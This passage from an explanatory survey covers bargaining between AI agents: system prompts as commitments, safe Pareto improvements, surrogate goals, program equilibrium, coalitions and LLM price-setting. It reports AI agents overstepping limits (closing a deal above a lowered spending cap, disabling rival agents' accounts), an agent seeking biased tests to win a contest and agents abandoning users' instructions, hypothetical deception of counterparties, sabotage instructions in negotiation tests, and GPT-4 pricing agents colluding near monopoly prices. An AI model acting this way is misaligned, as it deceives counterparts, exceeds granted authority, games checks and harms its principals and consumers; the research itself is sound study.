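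A visible price floor is not much use either if the owner can lower it later. Once the buyer has refused $90, the owner would rather take $80 than lose the sale, so the buyer has a reason to refuse and wait. Changes made earlier do less damage. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts until they become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, but there are many more equilibria, including one where the firms earn the highest possible joint profit.

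### Is a system prompt an observable contract?

An owner could put the $90 floor in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation starts, but the buyer would not normally be able to see it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls this problem cross-organisational opacity. A firm cannot inspect the design, settings or current state of another firm's agent, and each firm keeps its own logs.

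A system prompt is therefore a secret contract by default. The agent could quote it to the buyer, but an agent with no price floor could make up the same quotation. Even if the prompt were genuine, the owner could rewrite it seconds after the buyer refused.

A marketplace could make a prompt more like an observable contract by showing it to both sides and locking it until the talks end. Reid and colleagues suggest that shared platforms offer smart contracts for binding promises, and certificates that prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. For example, a buyer could prove that it has enough money without showing its bank balance. An owner might use such a certificate to prove that the floor is $90 while keeping the rest of the prompt private, which would matter if the prompt also said that the owner would really accept $60.

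Katz's exception may be important for AI agents. Many firms build their agents on the same few commercial models, and a buyer may know from experience that the seller's model concedes slowly whatever its instructions. That tendency could commit the seller even though nobody intended it to. However, Reid and colleagues point out that a firm usually cannot tell which model the other side is using unless the platform's rules require disclosure.

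### When an agent departs from its mandate

So far, the agents have followed their orders exactly, but an agent may interpret an instruction differently from how its principal meant it. Reid and colleagues call this difference the specification–execution gap. An owner who has promised to deal fairly may ask for "the best price you can get", and the agent might invent a rival bidder to get it. A new employee would probably know that this was unacceptable, but an AI agent does not automatically know its firm's standards and faces no real consequences for breaking them. Two agents can also understand a word such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently, and each believe that the other has agreed to its terms.

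Such mistakes are harder to undo across organisations, because the other firm may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The talks last several days, and partway through the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's main recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

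To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent confirm its authority before the final commitment, that both agents exchange a structured statement of the terms, that people approve large transactions, and that platforms allow a cooling-off period.

These safeguards can weaken a commitment. If a person at the owner's firm can change the $90 floor, the buyer can offer $80 and ask the agent to pass the offer on to that person. Orders that nobody can change make the strongest commitment, but nobody can correct a mistake in them. A principal could get some of both advantages by letting a person veto a deal but not lower the floor during the talks.

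### Safe Pareto improvements

Two principals who fear that their tough agents will lose the sale could agree on $80 in advance. But an owner who expects the buyer's agent to accept $90 would give up $10 by agreeing, and the buyer may be just as confident of paying only $70. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each side has a reason to claim such confidence even if it has none.

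Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for changes to the agents' instructions that would help the principals without any agreement about what would otherwise happen. Let G be the original game. The principals can tell their agents to play another game, S, which leaves out some of the actions in G and may give the agents different utilities to pursue. Write Π(G) and Π(S) for the outcomes that the agents would reach in each game, and uᵢ for the real utility of principal i. Then S is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, with certainty,

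uᵢ(Π(S)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i.

The improvement is strict if there is also some chance that at least one principal does better. The certainty requirement excludes deals that are better only on average, which the principals could identify only by estimating how their agents would play.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert with oil under it. Each country appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. In each pair of payoffs, Aliceland's comes first.

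| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Either choice with an army beats either choice without one, whatever the other country does. Both representatives will therefore raise armies, which leaves the four cells at the top left. These form a game of Chicken in which war follows if both make demands.

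The countries now tell their representatives not to raise armies, which leaves the four cells at the bottom right. They also tell the representatives to act as if each country gets −3 when both make demands, although each really gets 1. To the representatives, the new game has the same payoffs as the armed one, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both make demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the countries get what they would have got before.

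Neither country needs to know how likely war was. If the representatives would have played the symmetric equilibrium, for instance, each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war would have been one in sixteen. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could raise an army and take the desert. Contracts that refer to each other, or programs that read each other's code, could enforce the condition.

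The same idea could keep the sale from failing. The principals could agree that if both agents insist, the sale will go through at $80, but that the agents must bargain as if it would fail. If each agent insists half the time, each principal's average gain rises from $15 to $20. This pretence is needed because, if the agents counted the $80 sale as a success, each would do better to insist whatever the other did. An owner whose opponent would have yielded at $90 would then get only $80, so the change would no longer be safe.

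### What the agents have to do

Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument depends on two assumptions about the agents. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions does not change how they play. Second, once the dominated actions are removed, they play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming the actions and changing the scale of each player's utility.

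The first assumption can fail if the agents expect to meet again, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, or if they can make further commitments of their own.

The second assumption conflicts with some evidence about people. Schelling's focal points depend on names and context, which an isomorphism ignores. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. This is a fair answer for the theory, but anyone using the theory must then know which details matter to the agents. The assumption also includes scale invariance, which Roth and Malouf's subjects violated when they could see each other's payoffs. The desert example avoids that problem because the numbers in the two games are identical.

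Giving agents false payoffs may be awkward in practice, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a method that does not need them. The agents choose between tokens with no meaning of their own, and the principals commit in advance to what they will do after each combination of tokens. In one example, the original game is Chicken with an extra action for the second player, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player always does better by swerving, so it would never choose to concede.

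| Agents' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When only the first agent picks the "dare" token, the second player concedes and the first gives it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so the two games are isomorphic, and no player is worse off in any row. If both agents pick "dare", the principals must still go through with the original crash with probability 5/12, because otherwise the agents would have less to fear and might play differently. The method also relies on scale invariance, meaning that the agents play the same way when the payoffs are rescaled.

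These improvements do not exist in every game. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments between the principals made improvements much more common and also larger. If the principals can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the tokens, an improvement exists in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed.

### Surrogate goals

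In the desert example, both countries had to change their instructions, but sometimes only one principal needs to. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two robots that each choose one of two projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot always has a reason to steal the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust the robot's goals so that it chooses between the projects as before. The second robot then doesn't need to guard the resource. Whichever projects the robots would have chosen, both owners gain at least one point.

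A surrogate goal applies this approach to threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra goal that its principal doesn't care about, in the hope that threats will target that goal instead of something the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the name in a 2017 blog post.

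Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example of a surrogate goal. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out this threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

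When A threatened B earlier, A got 7 and B got 3 if B complied, while A got 1 and B got −3 if A carried out the threat. Suppose A instead threatens to destroy something of its own. Carrying out this threat also leaves A with 1, but B gets 2, the same as it would get by walking away. If B's agent complies 80% of the time with either threat, A gets 5.8 on average in both cases, while B's average rises from 1.8 with the original threat to 2.8 with the new one.

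Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn the same amount of money, and measured how often the models gave in. They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained the surrogate goal
- fine-tuning, or further training on examples
- a three-step procedure, in which a model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original
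- the same procedure with a model specially trained to translate

The simple prompt did much worse than the other methods. Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, and the three-step procedure was nearly as close. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' decisions by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

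The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old, and newer models may follow a simple prompt better. Still, the result gives reason to question the assumption that agents play isomorphic games the same way, because the models responded differently to two threats with the same structure when one was visibly harmless. The experiment tested only the target of the threats, so it gives no evidence that a real threatener would choose to burn money.

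### Would the other side accept?

Once Alice has switched to a harmless threat, Bob would benefit from an agent that ignores it, so she has good reason to suspect that he secretly told his agent to do that. If she does suspect it, she will go back to the advertisements. A surrogate goal therefore has the same problem as any secret contract. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. Verifying a commitment afterwards may be easier than inspecting an agent beforehand.

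Even if Alice believes Bob, she has no reason to switch to the harmless threat, because both threats work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly more likely to give in to the harmless threat, which would give her a reason to switch but leave him slightly worse off. He could also make it less likely to give in to the real threat, but this could hurt him if Alice never learned about the surrogate goal.

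Alice may also know things that Bob does not. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who alone knows how much each threat would cost to carry out. Suppose Bob thinks the advertisements would cost Alice $100, but she can get them for $60. She would rather run the advertisements than burn $100. If Bob's agent took a threat to burn $60 just as seriously, Alice would find that threat attractive. But anyone who would have had to pay $100 for the advertisements could then threaten Bob for $60 too, so he might face more threats than before.

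Another worry is that principals will demand more once a failed negotiation does less harm, much as insured people may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches ways to prevent conflict between AI systems, expects parties to refuse a safe Pareto improvement if they think joining it will lead the other side to bargain harder. One proposed condition is that a party make the same demand whether or not the other side joins. A stricter one is that it make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An owner who sets a floor of $90 in either case meets the first condition, but fails the stricter one if they would have set only $80 without the prospect of a safe fallback. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary. If it is the stricter one, a principal may need to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding what to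 demand.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the desert example, the countries could replace war with an outcome where Aliceland takes the desert peacefully. Aliceland would prefer this to the original proposal and Bobbesia would not, although both countries would prefer either proposal to war. If each insists on its favourite, they have a new bargaining problem and may end up with the old instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whatever improvement the other proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In disputes like this one, a country that does so still avoids war but gives up some of the benefit. If both countries do this, they need another rule for choosing an improvement.

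Finally, a safe Pareto improvement is better than a particular default. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory, that default is to let the agents play the original game as well as they can. Oesterheld has pointed out that a safe Pareto improvement may not be better than every other instruction a principal could give. In the sale, an owner who is sure that the buyer would yield to a visible $90 floor expects to gain $30 from it. Making it safe for ordinary agents to insist gives that owner no reason to drop the floor.

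## Agents that can read each other's code

Aliceland and Bobbesia could use programs that read each other's code to make their disarmament conditional. Such programs can even make cooperation an equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players face only once.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

A computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this fact to change the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

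Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before. If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets at most 1 instead of 3, so neither gains by switching. The two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium between programs that can each read the other's code before acting. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium.

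Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem: in a program equilibrium, players can get any payoffs they could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 1. Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, this one doesn't need patient players, because punishment comes in the same round as the deviation instead of in later rounds.

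The payoffs can be unequal, as in the repeated game. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5 if both submit the same program, which makes B cooperate and A toss a coin between cooperating and defecting when the two texts match. If B submitted a different program, A's program would defect and B would get at most 1, so B has no reason to switch.

### The same policy in different words

Exact matching fails even when programs differ only trivially. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, is enough to make the other program defect. Two firms that wrote the same policy in different words would get 1 each instead of 3. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.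 A player could list other acceptable programs, but someone would have to judge each one in advance.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

### Cooperation based on proofs

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can get more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

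It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can show that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument for FairBot has four steps:

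1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. The statement would then be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds such a proof and cooperates.

The same argument does not show that two FairBots will defect against each other, because a FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates, not when it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

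The two FairBots do not need identical code, or even the same programming language, to cooperate. A real program would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes out the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof.

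FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Simulation that stops by chance

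*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler way to avoid endless simulation. With a small probability, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

Suppose the probability is 10% and two of these programs meet. Each simulation has a 10% chance of stopping and otherwise starts another, so the chain has ten runs on average. The last run cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate.

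An opponent that always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. An opponent that cooperates half the time averages about 2.4. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3, which is better than either. With these payoffs, the chance of stopping must be at most one third, because above that an opponent could gain by defecting occasionally.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider simulation more practical than proof, and note that a simulation-based program responds in the same way to any two programs that behave alike. But they show that simulation cannot support every division in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers. According to *A Note on the Compatibility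 of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a simulation-based program and a proof-based one can cooperate with each other.

### When programs make conflicting demands

Letting programs read each other's code does not settle how they divide a gain. If the owner's program accepts no less than $90 and the buyer's program offers no more than $70, the sale fails. As in a commitment race, the principals have an incentive to commit first, which they now do by choosing code.

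*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their principals to meet.

| Both assistants choose | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each principal may expect the other to send a program that asks for its principal's favourite slot but yields to an unconditional demand. The best reply to such a program is one that always demands one's own favourite slot. If both principals reason this way, their assistants choose different slots, so the principals don't meet and both get 0.

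DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate. Each contains a default program, such as one that always demands slot 1, and follows these steps:

1. Check whether the other program can renegotiate too. If it can't, play the default against it.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same Pareto improvement on that result, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the default result.

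If both programs replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. This is a safe Pareto improvement, because no principal does worse whatever the defaults are. A principal who is certain that the other side won't punish willingness to renegotiate also loses nothing by submitting such a program.

The programs might still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A shared rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one on which no Pareto improvement exists. They prove that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, principals have no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee each principal at least its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. In the example, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, so each principal gets at least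 1.

The first principal can safely accept slot 3 as a fallback because it gives the second principal only 1, the same as slot 1, so the second principal gains nothing by rejecting slot 1. If the fallback gave the second principal more than 1, it could have a reason to reject slot 1.

This guarantee is worth little in the sale. A price of $60 is efficient but gives the owner no gain, and a price of $100 is efficient but gives the buyer none. The guaranteed minimum is therefore zero for both, the same as if the sale failed. If the price had to be between $70 and $90, the minimum would be $10 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the principals' beliefs may leave them with only the minimum.

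### Do language models fit the theory?

A language model's behaviour depends on its prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that one agent cannot interpret another's weights, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Simulation needs no proof, but a firm would have to let its rival run a copy of its agent, which the rival could use to find out the firm's reservation price.

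Each side would also need evidence that the agent it inspected was the one negotiating. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes secure hardware that certifies which weights and system prompt produced an output. The owner can keep the prompt private by publishing only a digital fingerprint of it. But many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) points out that the company would have to change its systems to provide such certificates, and that this is usually infeasible for large services.

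A certificate identifies the agent but does not predict its behaviour. Identification would be enough for Tennenholtz's exact matching, but exact copies are rare. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two agents would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions to be exact copies. Agents for a buyer and a seller would normally have different instructions.

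Partial information about an opponent may still help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs that have only the probability of facing each possible opponent. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that evolved when successful programs spread.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a simple kind of partial information, a score from 0% to 100% for how similar each model was to the other player, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

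Some models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose a model expects the other player to match its choice 80% of the time and defect otherwise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it would average 2.4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. This reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. It also leaves an agent open to deception. The Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise, so a false score might lead an agent to cooperate with one that will defect.

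With a mediator, agents might not need to read each other's code. Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators that publish their full plan in advance and make moves for any player who delegates to them. A mediator could, for example, cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, which gives players the same incentives as Tennenholtz's program. Of the four mechanisms they compared, mediation and contracts were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate.

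### Tests with readable strategies

Agents can also submit a short program or a written policy to negotiate for them, which is much easier to read than a model's weights. Earlier software made little use of its opponents' code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

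Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every identifier was scrambled. This task is easier than FairBot's, which is to determine whether the other program will cooperate with FairBot itself.

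More recent results are stronger, though for simpler programs. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 programs whose moves depended only on the visible state of a game. Readers given only plain-language descriptions of the programs correctly predicted the move in all 755 sampled situations.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game about collecting coins. The agents then saw each other's code and wrote new programs. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

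Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In simulations where more successful types became more common, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the agents told only to maximise their score always took over.

The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit-for-tat. This is weak evidence for program equilibrium, because repeated play can sustain cooperation without anyone reading code. Lin and colleagues solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task by using a language model to rewrite one program in response to another. Those games do not test whether programs can settle a conflict over how much each side gets.

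Glass's own experiment removed repeated play and replaced code with nine strategies written in plain English. In the game, one player either splits 60 units equally or takes everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Each strategy played every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

| Strategy | Total score |
|---|---|
| Share only with those who would share in return | 59.1 |
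| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

When the top strategy plays against itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, as with FairBot. Claude chose sharing without a proof. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal.

The scores depend on the mix of strategies. A neutral model carried out every strategy as written, but two firms would have to agree on who interprets their policies and make sure that neither agent could depart from its policy during the talks.

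## More than two parties: coalitions and collusion

With only two parties, each needs the other's consent to gain anything. With three or more, some can make a deal that leaves out the rest, which changes what everyone can demand.

### Coalitions, the core and the Shapley value

A coalition is a group of parties that can make a binding agreement among themselves. Its value is the total gain its members can secure without outside help. A division of the total gain among all the parties is in the core if no coalition could get more for its members by breaking away.

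Suppose any two of three parties, A, B and C, can divide a prize of 1 between them, as in a majority vote. A party alone gets nothing. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4. B, who now has nothing, can offer C an even split, and A can then make B a better offer. The bidding can go on indefinitely because the core is empty. A division in the core would have to give each pair at least 1. Adding these three conditions counts each party twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide.

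The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always gives an answer. Each party's share is the average amount it adds to the group's value when the parties join one at a time in random order. In the majority vote, the second party to join adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3. This division is not stable, because any two parties could leave and share 1 instead of their combined 2/3. The average contribution is one idea of a fair share, but it does not predict which parties will form the winning pair.

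The two ideas also disagree about the sale. Suppose the seller's reservation price is still $60, but two buyers would each pay $100 for the single item. The seller and either buyer can create the whole $40 surplus, while the two buyers can create nothing without the seller. If one buyer were about to gain even $5, the seller and the other buyer could do better by trading at a slightly higher price. The core therefore contains only one division, in which the price is $100 and the seller gets everything. (If the second buyer would pay only $70, every price from $70 to $100 is in the core.)

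To find the Shapley value, we can check who completes the first possible trade in each of the six orders of arrival. The seller does so in four of them and each buyer in one, so the seller gets 2/3 of the surplus ($26.67) and each buyer gets 1/6 ($6.67).

In the core, competition leaves the buyers with no leverage, because the seller loses nothing if one buyer refuses to trade while the other remains. The Shapley value gives the buyers something because it also counts the cases where only one of them has arrived and the seller needs that buyer.

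Both calculations leave out the possibility that the buyers agree to bid as one, which puts the seller back in the original two-party sale. At the usual price of $80, the buyers have $20 to share. Each gets $10, which is more than either the core or the Shapley value gives them, at the seller's expense. The agreement is fragile, because a buyer who secretly offered $85 would gain $15 instead of $10.

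### Six parties and a building project

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models with several competing stakeholders, adapts an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six agents discuss a project such as an airport. They represent its developer, a funder, and groups that would benefit from it, want to restrict it or oppose it. They have to settle five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each agent has a secret score for every deal and a minimum score it will accept. After 24 rounds, the developer proposes a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the developer and the funder. In the basic game, 55 deals would pass, including 12 that meet all six minimums.

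GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81% of games, and GPT-3.5 agents in 20%. GPT-4's success rate depended heavily on the prompt, falling as low as 15% with other instructions about how to reason before speaking. It also fell to 30% when the researchers raised the parties' minimums until only 17 deals could pass.

Abdelnabi and colleagues then told some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. They ran each version 20 times.

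| Agents' instructions | Games with a passing deal |
|---|---|
| All compromise | 81% |
| One party that wants restrictions is greedy | 57% |
| Two parties that benefit are greedy | 65% |
| The developer is greedy | 27% |
| One party sabotages the talks | 63% |
| One party sabotages the talks and targets a chosen victim | 58% |

Greedy agents could get more from the deals that passed, at the others' expense. But a greedy developer would have needed about three times the usual gain from each deal to make up for the deals it lost. The saboteur had instructions to isolate one party by backing deals that this party would hate and others might like. When no victim was chosen, the saboteur's proposals often went against the majority, and the other agents tended to side with the majority. The attack worked better when the saboteur wanted the same things as the developer and the funder, since the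 three could form a powerful coalition. The victim then scored lower in the final deal.

### Later models with competing instructions

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these experiments with other models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. They confirmed that greedy and hostile agents harm the group, but they disputed the test's usefulness for ranking models, because models performed inconsistently from one game to another. They also found that the original scoring code could inflate success rates, because it lowered the developer's minimum by 10 points and counted an earlier proposal when the developer's final one was unreadable. The 81% is therefore less certain than the finding that greedy agents harm the group.

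Most of the models in the replication were small, and none is recent. According to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), research on language models in games has focused on two-player games and largely neglected how agents form coalitions.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) studied groups of agents with conflicting orders. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with the newer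 Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Some of the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was much better than sabotage, but two of the three users lost what they had asked for through a contest they had never approved.

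Even agents with a common goal may fail to combine what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

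### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Sellers can combine against buyers by keeping prices high, just as two buyers can combine against a seller. Economists often study this in a simulated market where two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 per unit. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, both charge about $1.47 and each earns about $22 per 100 potential customers. If both charged $1.92, the price a monopolist would choose, each would earn about $34, while customers would pay 31% more and buy over a fifth less. But a seller that cut its price to $1.66 while the other stayed at $1.92 would earn $41 and leave the other with $20. The sellers face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is at least about 0.39.

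Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to do this without being told to collude and without communicating. The programs used Q-learning. Each kept an estimate of how much each price would earn in the long run, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and corrected its estimate after seeing the result.

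Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. On average, profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To check whether the programs had simply learned badly, the researchers also examined their strategies. In the setting they studied most closely, the two programs were playing best replies to each other in about half of the sessions, and in the rest they lost little by not doing so. The programs punished a price cut with a period of low prices, then gradually returned to high ones. When the discount factor was 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.39, the gain in profits, measured the same way, fell from over 80% to 16%.

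However, with mid-range settings the programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour.

### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, could write notes to themselves, and were told to maximise long-run profit. The prompt did not mention collusion or retaliation.

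The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included the point that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. A shop owner could choose that wording without intending to collude. Asking the model would not reveal the problem, since GPT-4's response was that it would not help sellers collude.

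To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 4 cents more on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. What the agents wrote about price wars therefore affected the prices they set.

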